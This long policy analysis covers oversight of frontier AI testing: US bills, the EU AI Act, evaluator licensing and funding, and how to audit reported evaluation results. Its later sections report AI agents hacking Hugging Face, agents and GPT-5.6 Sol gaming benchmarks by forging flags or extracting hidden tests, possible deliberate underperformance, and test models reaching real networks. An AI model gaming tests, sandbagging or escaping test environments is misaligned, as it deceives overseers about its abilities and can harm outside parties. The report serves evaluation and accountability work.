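Neither bill is close to becoming law. The FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), listed no further action as of 9 September. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December. By 1 December, Trahan was instead revising the bill and might advance it without him. According to Lau and colleagues, who cited Politico, her version would require more incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Gottheimer's bill went to the Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees. If the bills do not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, they will lapse and their sponsors will have to reintroduce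 them.

### What states could still require

If Congress does not act, the states may set the rules for private evaluators. California's SB 813 was an early model for the federal bill. In the version that state senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, the attorney general would designate private bodies to certify AI models and could revoke the designation on grounds similar to those in the FRONTIER Act. Certification would be voluntary, but certified developers would have a stronger defense in injury lawsuits.

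Under AB 1405, a lighter proposal that Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced the same year, AI auditors would enroll with a state agency, and members of the public could report their misconduct. Enrollment makes auditors easier to trace, but it is weaker than a license because the state does not first judge their competence. As introduced, both bills covered the people who check models, and neither gave the state a right to repeat their tests.

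The FRONTIER Act as introduced would bar states from imposing new duties on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting. A state could not, for example, require a developer to hand over a model for an outside evaluation. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists Illinois's SB 315, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act among the frontier-safety laws that the bill targets.

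The federal department would not gain that power either, so the bill could stop states from obtaining a model for replication without giving anyone in the federal government the same right. In return, state attorneys general could opt in to receive the assessment reports and could sue developers that broke the federal rules. Under Trahan's revision, federal law would override only less strict state laws, so a state could still have its own right to test.

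### The European Union's right to test

The EU AI Act (2024) already gives a public body this right. A provider, the company that puts a model on the European market, has extra duties if the model is capable enough to pose what the law calls systemic risk. It must evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The law presumes systemic risk for models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the American bill's threshold.

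The Code of Practice (2025) describes one way to meet those duties. Companies that sign it send the AI Office a report on each such model, normally by the time they release it. They also bring in independent external evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone suitable. The code sets criteria for these evaluators, but no public body licenses them, so the AI Office can question a poor evaluation but has no license to revoke.

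In return, the Commission has stronger powers over the company and its model. It can demand documents and other information. It can also evaluate the model, either when that information is not enough to judge whether the company is complying or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from its panel of independent scientists. The company may have to provide access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation, so it doesn't need every skill on its own staff.

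These conditions are broad, but they suit an inquiry into a specific doubt better than routine checks of randomly chosen results. If the Commission wanted to replicate a random tenth of all reported tests, it might have to explain why it needed access to each model.

After a bad result, the Commission can require the provider to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Since 2 August 2026 it has also been able to fine companies up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for refusing access for an evaluation. The FRONTIER Act mostly lacks such intermediate measures.

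### Access without a legal right

American officials and evaluators still rely mainly on promises. Executive Order 14409, issued on 2 June, explicitly did not authorize compulsory licensing or approval of models, and the White House accord on independent auditors has no legal force.

Anthropic has offered outsiders much closer access. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that all frontier developers host embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside the company and watch its safety practices as they happen. He wanted them to have "ongoing, employee-like access", and Anthropic planned to give them desks, badges and laptops. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly made the same commitment.

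An embedded evaluator could learn things that an auditor who visits twice a year would miss, such as which tests the staff abandoned and why. But without a law, the evaluator could see and share only what its contract with the company allowed, so an institute might be unable to use the evidence. The company could also end the arrangement if the findings became awkward.

### Hearing from staff in confidence

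People inside a company are often the first to know when a report leaves something out, but a dispute at OpenAI shows why they may hesitate to tell anyone.

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let researchers from two AI safety organizations, METR and Redwood Research, examine internal records, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). In early October the company fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, two of whom had helped investigate the attack. Korbak described himself as OpenAI's main technical contact for METR.

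The researchers believe OpenAI punished them for working with outsiders or for speaking up about safety. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that the company told him orally that it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He thought the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said the company accused him of talking too much to outside safety organizations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied.

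OpenAI rejects their account. In a statement carried by Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders wrote that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described. They said the dismissals were unrelated to raising safety concerns, and that the company was finalizing contracts with outside assessors and remained committed to embedding them. OpenAI did not publish its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell which side is right.

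Even if OpenAI is right, its staff may become more cautious. Wang warned that those who remained would conclude they could be next if they worked closely with outside groups. Employees who believe this will tell evaluators less, and the institute reading the evaluators' reports will not know what is missing. Still, a company has good reasons to control what its staff share, since details of its security or models could be misused. The law can protect both interests through a confidential channel, by naming a public body that must keep the information secret, defining what employees may tell it, and forbidding the company to punish them for doing so.

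The text before the U.S. House of Representatives includes only part of such a channel. Members of the public, presumably including employees, could confidentially report critical safety incidents to the under secretary. These include stolen model weights, loss of control over a model and harm from a catastrophic risk. An employee's report that the company had hidden unfavorable test runs from its IVO might not fit the definition. The under secretary would have to review reports from developers but could choose whether to review those from the public. IVOs would have a right of access to a developer's personnel, but the bill does not protect those people from being fired for what they tell the IVO. The June draft did include protections for whistleblowers at AI companies, Broadband Breakfast reported.

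California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars frontier developers from retaliating against safety staff who report a serious catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person within the company. Private evaluators such as METR are not on that list, so the law would offer little help in a dispute over what an employee told one of them. The EU protects people who report breaches of the AI Act, and the AI Office runs a confidential channel for such reports.

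### Who can test, license and act

The table compares the two American bills with existing rules and voluntary arrangements. Of these, only the EU's law now lets the state re-test a model without the developer's consent.

| Regime | Who tests or assesses | Who licenses the evaluator | May the state re-test? | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | The developer and its IVO | The under secretary of commerce | Not with its own staff; it may order another assessment by an IVO | Recommended fixes; an emergency order if catastrophe is imminent |
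| American AI Security Act (bill) | The NSA, before release | No one; the state tests | Yes, the NSA has access to the model | Release generally waits until the developer carries out the NSA's recommendations |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | The provider, with external evaluators for those who sign the code | No one | Yes, the Commission or experts it appoints | Required fixes, restriction, withdrawal or recall, and fines |
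| US voluntary arrangements | Developers, evaluators they choose, and federal agencies | No one | Only if the developer agrees | The developer decides |
| UK, current practice | AISI, alongside the developer | No one | Only if the developer agrees | AISI can advise and publish; the developer decides |

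## Setting requirements for tests and licensing the firms that run them

Before an institute hands over a test, such as the automated cyber benchmark, it must specify which risk the test must cover, what result would be worrying, how hard the tester must try to bring out the model's capabilities, which version to test, and what to record and report. Otherwise, the institute's right to demand the tester's data will be of little use, because the tester may not have produced the data it needs. The institute must then decide which firms are qualified to run the test.

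### What to specify before the test

A firm can build a test for whether a model is "able to take control of a company's Windows network without human help", and an auditor can check it, but "cyber ability" is too vague to test. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), asks outside evaluators to define what they are measuring this precisely and to explain why the chosen test measures it.

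The institute should also set the threshold before anyone sees a score, since a tester who chooses it afterwards can usually find a reason why the score is acceptable. The threshold also needs a rule for uncertainty. Suppose an institute worries about any model that can solve half the tasks of a certain kind, and a model solves 40 percent of those in the test. With 25 tasks, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 21 to 59 percent, so the model could well be able to solve half or more of such tasks. With 250 tasks, the interval is about 34 to 46 percent, which is below the threshold. A sensible rule would therefore apply the threshold to the top of the interval, not the score, which would also give testers a reason to use enough tasks.

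A test score is hard to interpret without a comparison. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model's results on chemical and biological tests only with those of earlier Gemini models. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, added the scores of human experts. The model beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. On one test, however, the experts had taken a harder version, so that comparison favours the model.

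Elicitation is harder to specify. If testers tune their prompts and settings on the same tasks used for the final score, the score may reflect luck or overfitting. The International Network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes. As a starting point, it suggests using two to five tasks for first experiments, 70 to 80 percent of the tasks for tuning, and the remaining 20 to 30 percent for the final score. On a benchmark of 100 tasks, that leaves only 20 to 30 for the final score, which again gives the wide interval in the example above. An institute would do better to set a minimum number of final tasks than a percentage.

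It could also set a minimum computing budget and a minimum number of attempts per task. A firm working for a fixed price will tend to stop at any minimum, so it could ask for scores at several computing budgets. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, the tester has not found the model's limit and should say so.

The institute also has to say which version of a model the firm should test. SecureBio, an organization that tests models for biological risks, asks developers for a version as close as possible to the one they will release, and for another without safety filters or safety training. Testing the first gives an idea of what an ordinary user could get from the model, and testing the second gives an idea of what someone could get after defeating the safeguards. A result for one version may not hold for the next, as OpenAI pointed out when AISI published its results for GPT-6.2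 Astra. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes tying each finding to a particular version and use, and having the evaluator review it when the developer updates the model.

The International Network advises keeping a record of everything the model received and produced, its interactions with the test environment, the output of any AI model that graded the answers, and the exact code and settings. It also advises labeling each log as a debugging, tuning or final run, which lets an auditor ask about runs that the tester left out of the final score. According to *Overview of the Code of Practice*, companies that sign the EU's code keep detailed safety records for at least ten years, twice as long as the FRONTIER Act would require for an IVO's reports.

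For the cyber benchmark, the requirements might look like this. The numbers are illustrative.

| Item | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Risk | Taking over a company network without human help |
| Threshold | Top of the 95 percent interval must be below 50 percent of tasks |
| Elicitation | At least 250 final tasks, separate from those used for tuning; scores at three computing budgets |
| Model | The planned release version and one without safeguards; new test after a major update |
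| Records | All runs, with labels, for ten years |
| Report | Full version to the institute; public version with reasons for any omission |

### Standards for reports and for evaluators

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues developed STREAM, the most detailed published standard for reports, with advice from 23 experts in government, companies, universities and civil society (*STREAM (ChemBio)*, 2025). Its first version covers benchmarks of chemical and biological ability. Its checklist includes what threat the test addresses, how the graders worked, which safeguards were on, how many times the tester ran the test, how well humans did, and what result would have changed the conclusion. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, the developer can show it to an outside body such as a safety institute and print that body's statement in the report. A reviewing institute would be well placed to provide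 this statement because it would already be reading the full reports.

Reed and colleagues, all of whom had worked on STREAM, applied it to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one report complied fully or in part. No report met the other seven, which include fully describing elicitation and stating concretely what result would have disproved the conclusions. The reports are old and predate STREAM, so they are better evidence of what companies leave out when nobody asks for it than of what they leave out today.

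The o3 report shows why such details matter. OpenAI ran a virology test in a format with one correct answer per question, and o3 scored 59 percent, the same as the older o1. The test's makers recommend a harder format in which the model must find all the correct answers. When they used it, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35, so the easier format had probably hidden a real improvement.

STREAM's main limit is that it rates the report and not the test. A firm could describe a useless test in full detail and still score well on the checklist. An institute therefore still needs requirements for the test and for the people who run it.

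AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, covers the evaluator's conduct. SecureBio, which helped write it, lists five parts: enough access and resources, few conflicts of interest, control over the analysis, open methods and results, and protection of sensitive information. SecureBio lets a developer see the report before publication and point out confidential business information, but does not let it remove a result for being unfavorable. If SecureBio withholds something, it states whether the omission materially affects its conclusions.

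Evaluators wrote AEF-1 for themselves, and there may be no one checking whether a firm that claims to follow it does. An institute could fix this by making the standard's main clauses conditions of a license. It might have to adapt those clauses for tests it runs jointly with others, since *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) used the standard to compare evaluation projects and found that it fits some of them imperfectly.

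### How much an audit can conclude

Readers also need to know how far to trust a favorable report, which Brundage and colleagues' four AI Assurance Levels are meant to show. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the higher levels, they take less on trust and examine the whole company, including how it makes safety decisions.

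Brundage and colleagues describe level 1 as the best of current practice and recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI. They think the leading developers should soon reach level 2, where auditors have more access to non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine company-level risks more broadly. Only at level 4 could auditors rule out that the company had deceived them in a way that mattered. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought levels 3 and 4 were not yet technically or organizationally feasible.

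Licensing a firm therefore cannot yet make its report proof that a developer was honest. An institute could require every report to show the audit's level on the front page, so that nobody mistakes a level 1 audit of one model for a judgment on the company. It would also need a rule for when findings expire. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to be published with its assumptions and to lapse automatically when a key assumption no longer holds.

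### Fixed procedures or required outcomes

An institute can prescribe how a test is run, for example by naming a benchmark and the settings for running it. It can instead require the firm to show that a model cannot do a certain thing, and let the firm choose the method.

Fixed procedures make results easier to compare and let an auditor check compliance quickly. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading developers, acknowledges that the lack of technical standards makes assessors' results difficult to compare. But fixed procedures can go out of date. A benchmark stops being useful once every new model scores near the top, and developers may start to train for it. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing*, an outline from the US standards agency, put specific test methods in an appendix because they are so diverse and some are immature. UK AISI has listed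 as an open question how flexible report templates should be.

Required outcomes last longer, because "cannot take over a company network" will still make sense when today's benchmarks are obsolete. But they are hard to check. When a firm reports that a model failed a task, the institute has to decide whether the firm tried hard enough to make the model succeed. An outcome rule therefore saves less staff time than it seems to, because much of the technical judgment moves from the people who write the rules to the people who audit the results.

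The International Network's guidance suggests a way to combine the two by separating how a model produces its answers from how the tester scores them. Scoring should always be the same, or differences between graders will look like differences between models. Prompts and settings may need to vary, because a prompt that suits one model can make another look weaker than it is. An institute could therefore set the scoring method, the threshold, the minimum effort and which records to keep, and let the firm choose how to get the best performance from the model, provided it records its choices.

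Setting requirements and licensing firms works only where someone can reliably measure the risk. Kalkar and colleagues would separate the criteria that evaluators can already measure from those they cannot, and add obligations as methods improve. They would also accept "insufficient evidence" as a valid result, so that a developer gains nothing by withholding what the evaluator needs. If an institute insisted on a pass or a fail for every risk, evaluators would report definite results even for risks that nobody yet knows how to test.

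### Deciding which firms may test

Kalkar and colleagues would approve firms for particular kinds of work, so a firm qualified to judge AI tutors in schools would not automatically be allowed to test whether AI can help with cyberattacks. If no single firm has all the skills for a job, several could do it together, with one of them answerable for the result. California's SB 813, which became law in September 2026, similarly requires firms applying to be independent verification organizations (IVOs) to show expertise, independence and documented methods, but it does not require developers to use one.

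Certificates are weak evidence of competence as long as nobody agrees on what to certify. Proficiency testing is a better check. An outside body gives the evaluator a case to which the body already knows the answer. Forensic laboratories do this, and where possible they mix the test cases into ordinary work so that analysts don't know which cases are tests. For AI, the case would be a model with a planted property, such as a hidden skill or a tendency to sabotage certain tasks.

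Anthropic tried something similar in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Its researchers trained a model with a hidden goal of exploiting known errors in the software that scores a model's answers during training. Four teams then tried to identify the goal. The three that had the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model questions and read its replies, failed.

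The exercise shows that blind testing of auditors is practical, but also that an auditor may fail for lack of access rather than skill. An accreditor should therefore give an applicant the access it would have in a real job. The four teams also knew there was something to find. An accreditor should include some clean models, because otherwise a firm that always raises the alarm would pass. It should also use several models, because a firm that guesses has a 1 in 2 chance of being right about one model but only a 1 in 64 chance of being right about all six.

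The White House accord calls for outside assessors but does not define who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, as Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*. She runs a firm that sells accredited assessments, so stricter rules could bring her business, but she is right that the accord leaves these terms undefined. Two companies could both honor it with audits of very different quality. Kalkar and colleagues would bar people from assessing a company if they or their close family own shares in it, and would stop evaluators from selling advice on fixing the problems they find. American law restricts financial auditors in similar ways.

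Evaluators can also have ties to developers that are not financial. Kalkar and colleagues cite research showing that evaluators and developers' staff often move in the same social circles and share similar ideas about AI risk, which an ownership rule would not cover. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends rotating evaluators so that they don't grow too close to companies they assess repeatedly. But the pool of qualified people is small, and a newcomer needs time to learn how a developer works, so frequent rotation would lose some expertise.

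An evaluator must also handle the model safely, because outside access creates security risks. *Secure Third Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), a study by the British security institute RUSI with support from Google, sorts these risks into categories and matches them with controls. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* lists possible controls such as background checks, company-managed devices, limited sessions and logs of what each evaluator does. It also warns that giving a developer too much control over an evaluator's notes could damage the evaluator's independence. An accreditor can help by inspecting the evaluator's security, so that the developer has less reason to insist on its own arrangements.

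The test environment needs its own inspection because models in cyber tests are instructed to attack a target. In 2026, models reached real companies during tests that the evaluation firm Irregular ran or hosted, so even a firm that specializes in testing dangerous models can have trouble containing them. State institutes also make configuration errors. A mistake like AISI's misconfigured router could give a model internet access if it occurred at the outer boundary of a test environment.

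The International Network advises evaluators to isolate tests carefully and to turn off internet access unless the test needs it, which also stops models from looking up answers. But it mostly leaves agent tests, which carry the most risk of a breach, to other guidance. An accreditor could require a firm to have someone outside the project try to break out of the test environment before each new test, to monitor the environment's network traffic during the test, and to name a person who can stop the test. When one organization designs a test and another hosts it, the contract should specify which one checks the environment's outside connections, because otherwise each could assume the other had done it.

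Kalkar and colleagues argue that the body that accredits testing firms should not run evaluations, because it would then have a conflict of interest. A safety institute that both accredited firms and replicated their results would have this problem. If its result differed from a firm's, it would be judging a dispute in which it was a party, with the firm's license at stake. A separate accreditation service, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose for Britain, avoids most of this conflict. The accreditor would still depend on the institute for technical advice, so a firm that loses its license should be able to appeal to experts who had no part in the original dispute.

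### Who chooses and pays the assessor

Even a competent firm has a reason to be lenient if the developer chooses it, pays it and can replace it. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid agencies to rate their securities and could go to another agency if the first did not give the top rating. Many securities built on risky mortgages got top ratings, and investors relied on those ratings. Reformers have proposed three main ways to avoid this conflict of interest in AI testing.

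The simplest option is for the state to assign the assessor and charge the developer. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can already order an independent review of a financial firm, appoint the reviewer and make the firm pay. State assignment moves the choice from the developer to officials, who may have their own reasons to prefer a friendly assessor. The White House's treatment of the US center makes this a practical concern.

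The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse between developers and auditors that would accredit the auditors, collect fees from the industry and assign each audit neutrally. The main objection is that the fee would be opt-in, so the developers with the most to hide could stay out. The proposal also responds to Supreme Court decisions that, according to the paper, will weaken the independence of federal agencies, but a federal clearinghouse could face some of the same political pressure. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that the Frontier Model Forum start a common fund. Each evaluator would then depend less on a single client, but the industry would still control the money.

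Kalkar and colleagues would make the fee compulsory. A separately governed administrator would choose and pay the evaluators and hold a reserve for replication and retesting that neither the companies nor the original evaluators could block. The reserve would be especially useful to a reviewing institute, which would not have to find new money each time a result looked doubtful.

The third remedy is compulsory insurance. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay republished by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), argues that an insurer has a better reason to assess a developer accurately, because it loses its own capital if it underestimates the risk. This is an advantage over an auditor, who gets the same fee whether or not the model turns out to be safe.

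The objection is that insurance works worst for the largest disasters. Suppose an insurer covers losses up to $1 billion, and a $50 billion accident has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year. The insurer's expected loss is $1 million a year, while society's is $50 million. The insurer would have little reason to spend more than $1 million on a test that made the accident less likely, though the test might be worth far more to everyone else. Insurers also have no record of AI catastrophes on which to base prices, and some may refuse to cover the risk.

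Of the three options, assigning testing firms through a compulsory fund looks best suited to tests of catastrophic risk, because it stops developers from choosing their own testers without relying on their goodwill or on an insurer's limited capital. Insurance could still add pressure on developers to reduce smaller, more frequent harms.

### Supervising private auditors

Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" for AI, modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The PCAOB is a nonprofit corporation that Congress created in 2002, after the Enron scandal, to supervise the firms that audit public companies. Public companies and securities brokers must fund it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission approves its budget.

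The PCAOB inspects the largest audit firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Its inspectors choose most audits because they look risky, for example when the client is large or its accounts are complicated, and they pick some at random. The audit firm has no say in the choice. The inspectors usually examine the difficult parts of an audit rather than repeat all of it.

In 2024, inspectors found that in 39 percent of the audits they reviewed, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The rate had been 46 percent the year before. Among the four largest American firms, it fell from 26 to 20 percent. These are high rates for a profession with detailed standards and two decades of supervision, so an AI institute should expect to find many weak reports in its first years.

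An auditor can reach the right answer with too little evidence, so the rates do not mean that 39 percent of the companies published false accounts. The rates also do not describe audits in general, because inspectors choose audits that are more likely to have problems. Suppose evaluators file 200 reports in a year, of which 40 are risky and 160 routine, and that half of the risky ones and a tenth of the routine ones are deficient. Overall, 18 percent of the reports are deficient, but an inspector who reads 20 risky reports and five routine ones would expect to find deficiencies in 42 percent of them. A fall in the rate from one year to the next may also mean only that the inspectors chose different files. To learn whether evaluators were improving, an AI institute would have to draw a random sample of reports every year and publish those results separately.

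Weak reports must also have consequences for the evaluator. Kalkar and colleagues would give it a deadline for minor corrections and make it pay for new analysis or tests when its conclusions lack support. An evaluator with serious or repeated failures could not take new assignments and might lose its license. With only a handful of evaluators, each producing perhaps ten reports a year, deficiency rates would be too unstable to guide these decisions, so the institute would have to examine what went wrong in each case.

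## Checking the method behind a reported result

An institute that suspects a report is weak has to find out where the tester went wrong. It does this through a method audit, which traces the result back through the choices behind it. The auditor asks whether the test matches the risk, whether the tasks work, whether the tester tried hard enough, which model ran, how the tester scored the runs, how uncertain the score is, and whether the conclusion follows. The order matters because an early failure can make the later checks pointless. If the tasks are broken, for example, a narrow confidence interval doesn't make the score meaningful.

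### Does the test match the risk?

An auditor can judge a tester's choices only if the tester has explained them. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, argue that regulation should make developers list the assumptions behind their evaluations and defend each one, with outside experts reviewing the defense. For a model that already exists, they name three main assumptions:

- the tester has considered every relevant way the model could cause harm
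- the test tasks are good stand-ins for the dangerous ones
- the tester has brought out the model's full ability

When a test task stands in for a real one, a low score is reassuring only if a model that fails the test would also fail at the real task. For example, a test might require a model to discover a new software flaw before it can enter a company's network. A model that can't find one scores zero, but it might still break into a real network by tricking an employee into revealing a password.

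Reviewers can determine whether a test is relevant to a risk from the threat model, the tester's written account of how the harm would happen. It should explain why an attacker could not avoid the step that the test measures. A poor threat model names a well-known benchmark and a broad field of risk without explaining how they are connected.

A developer that uses today's results to argue that its next model will be safe must also assume, among other things, that warning signs will appear long enough before the dangerous ability for someone to notice them and stop. Barnett and Thiergart think nobody can justify this assumption at present, because no one can predict how long the gap will be, or whether there will be one.

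They would halt development if a developer could not justify its assumptions, which is the most debatable part of their proposal. They think developers may be able to justify the assumptions about misuse, since a tester can have advantages that an attacker lacks, such as being able to fine-tune the model. But they don't see how anyone could currently show that a test had found the limit of what a model can do on its own. Taken literally, their rule could stop most work on high-risk models, whatever the tests found.

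An institute can use Barnett and Thiergart's list without adopting the halt. They say that tests with unjustified assumptions are still worth running, but that nobody should use them to argue that a model is safe. An auditor could therefore accept such a test as evidence of danger when the model succeeds, but not as evidence of safety when it fails.

### Do the tasks work?

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, shows how many faults can remain in a test after careful preparation. It consists of 500 programming problems from open-source projects. A model reads a description of a bug, writes a fix, and passes if the fix passes a set of hidden tests. OpenAI made this version in 2024 by having three experienced engineers screen each of 1,699 problems.

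OpenAI reexamined the benchmark in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). It took the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts and had at least six engineers review each one. Another team then checked every flaw they reported. OpenAI found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4 percent). In 49, the tests required a detail that a correct fix didn't need, such as a function with a particular name. In 26, the tests checked for features that the problem description never mentioned. The other seven had various flaws.

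Those 82 problems make up 16.4 percent of the full benchmark. If no model could fairly pass them, the highest score a model could fairly earn would be 83.6 percent. The best reported score at the time was 80.9 percent, up from 74.9 percent six months earlier, so some of the apparent slowdown in progress may have come from the test. A reviewer who saw only the scores could have concluded that the models were reaching their limits, a mistake that would be falsely reassuring in a test of a dangerous ability.

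Other faults pushed the scores up, and an auditor can't assume that these cancel out the faults that pushed them down. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce some of the original fixes or problem descriptions, which means the models had seen this material in training. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible.

The 59.4 percent figure applies only to problems that a strong model often failed. Choosing those problems also made the audit unlikely to catch the opposite fault, tests so lax that wrong solutions pass. OpenAI did find lax tests when it audited SWE-bench Pro, the benchmark it had recommended as a replacement. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the 731 public tasks were broken, and it withdraws the recommendation. The best models had passed 80.3 percent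 of the tasks, so if 30 percent were broken, those models must have passed at least a third of the broken ones.

Careful reviewers disagreed about how many tasks were broken. AI agents supervised by a researcher labeled 200 as broken, while human engineers labeled 249. An auditor should therefore report how reviewers reached their count, especially when the score is close to a threshold.

To make this check, the auditor needs the tasks, the scoring code, the reference solutions and a selection of transcripts. The auditor can start with tasks that every model fails and hard tasks that weak models pass. It is a bad sign if no person has solved the tasks, or if the tester won't show them to anyone. A tester may reasonably fear that secret tasks will leak, but the auditor can read them on the tester's premises.

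Broken tasks can also change how a model behaves. Before OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the company had given them tasks from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must attack software through a specified weakness. Some tasks were impossible because the weakness did not allow the attack. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents that began looking for ways to cheat usually had an impossible task.

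### Did the tester try hard enough, and on which model?

An outside firm may report a low score because it lacks a tool or setting that the developer's staff use. The elicitation records show what the firm tried, but the auditor also needs the best result anyone at the developer has obtained. If the firm reports 30 percent and an internal team has reached 50 percent with a tool the firm never received, the lower score is misleading even though the firm did nothing wrong.

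METR uses an assurance checklist to have developers confirm or deny, in writing, the assumptions behind a test. One assumption is that METR's access is good enough to match the best performance the company has seen. Another is that the company knows of no ability that appears only with tools or settings it has withheld. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes the checklist as an advance made during its evaluation of GPT-5. METR still relies on the company's word, but a specific false statement is easier to detect and punish than a vague omission.

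A model may also hold back on purpose. The auditor needs the model's raw reasoning to check for this, since a summary could omit the relevant lines. When METR evaluated GPT-5, it used AI to review the model's reasoning, which helped it conclude that the model was probably not underperforming deliberately. Such a review is less convincing if the developer penalized the model in training for expressing bad intentions, because the model may have learned to leave them out, a concern METR's checklist also covers.

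The auditor then checks which model produced the results. The run logs should record which safeguards were on and give an exact identifier for the model and its settings, which the auditor can compare with the developer's release records. Describing the model as "a near-final version" is inadequate unless the tester lists every later change and explains why none would alter the result.

### Which runs count?

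To check the scoring, an auditor needs the scoring rules, dated before the first run; the code that applied them; and a list of all runs, with a reason for each exclusion. If the logs contain 300 runs and the final table 260, the auditor should be able to trace the missing 40. The auditor also needs to read some of the successful runs as well as the failures. In the ExploitGym tests, a model had to retrieve a secret string, called a flag, to prove it had broken into the target. The agents worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking in. As METR understands it, OpenAI had no check to reject answers obtained this way, so the cheating runs would have counted as successes.

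METR's June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much can depend on how evaluators treat cheating. METR (2026) tried to measure the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The test had more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

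METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with its usual harness. In one task, the model hid code in its early submissions to reveal the tests it would have to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

| How METR counted the cheating runs | Time horizon | 95 percent interval |
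|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | None given; beyond the test's reliable range |

A made-up example shows why the results differ so much. Suppose a model makes 20 attempts at long tasks. It succeeds without cheating in eight, fails without cheating in six and cheats in six. Its success rate is 40 percent if cheating counts as failure, 57 percent if the tester drops those runs, and 70 percent if cheating counts as success. The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate falls to half, so the model's horizon is shorter than these tasks under the first rule and longer under the other two.

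Each of these rules can skew the result. Counting cheating as failure may understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as success treats exploiting a flaw in the test as equivalent to doing the work. Dropping the runs left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. The upper end of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

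The same runs produced all three figures, and each could mislead a reviewer who saw it alone. With only the 11.3-hour figure, a reviewer would see a fairly ordinary frontier model, which Transformer put about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. The reviewer would miss the record rate of cheating, which may matter more for safety than the time horizon does. A reviewer who saw only the 270-hour figure, nearly seven working weeks, might want emergency measures without knowing that the number depended on exploits. The 71-hour figure would look reasonable to anyone who didn't see its interval.

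### How uncertain is the score, and does the conclusion follow?

To check an interval, the auditor needs the result of every run on every task, because repeated runs can make a small test look large. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks 20 times each, solving five every time and failing the other five every time. Treating the 200 runs as independent gives a score of 50 percent with an interval of about 43 to 57. But the test covers only ten tasks, and counting each task once gives an interval of about 19 to 81. A bad answer gives a score with no interval, or with an interval that treats repeated runs of the same task as independent.

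The last check is whether the evidence supports the report's conclusions. METR did not consider any of its three time horizons for Sol a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol's software and research abilities were not far beyond those of the best existing models, and that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. METR based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI progress. An auditor would therefore have to examine those scores too, since the conclusions depend on them more than on METR's own test.

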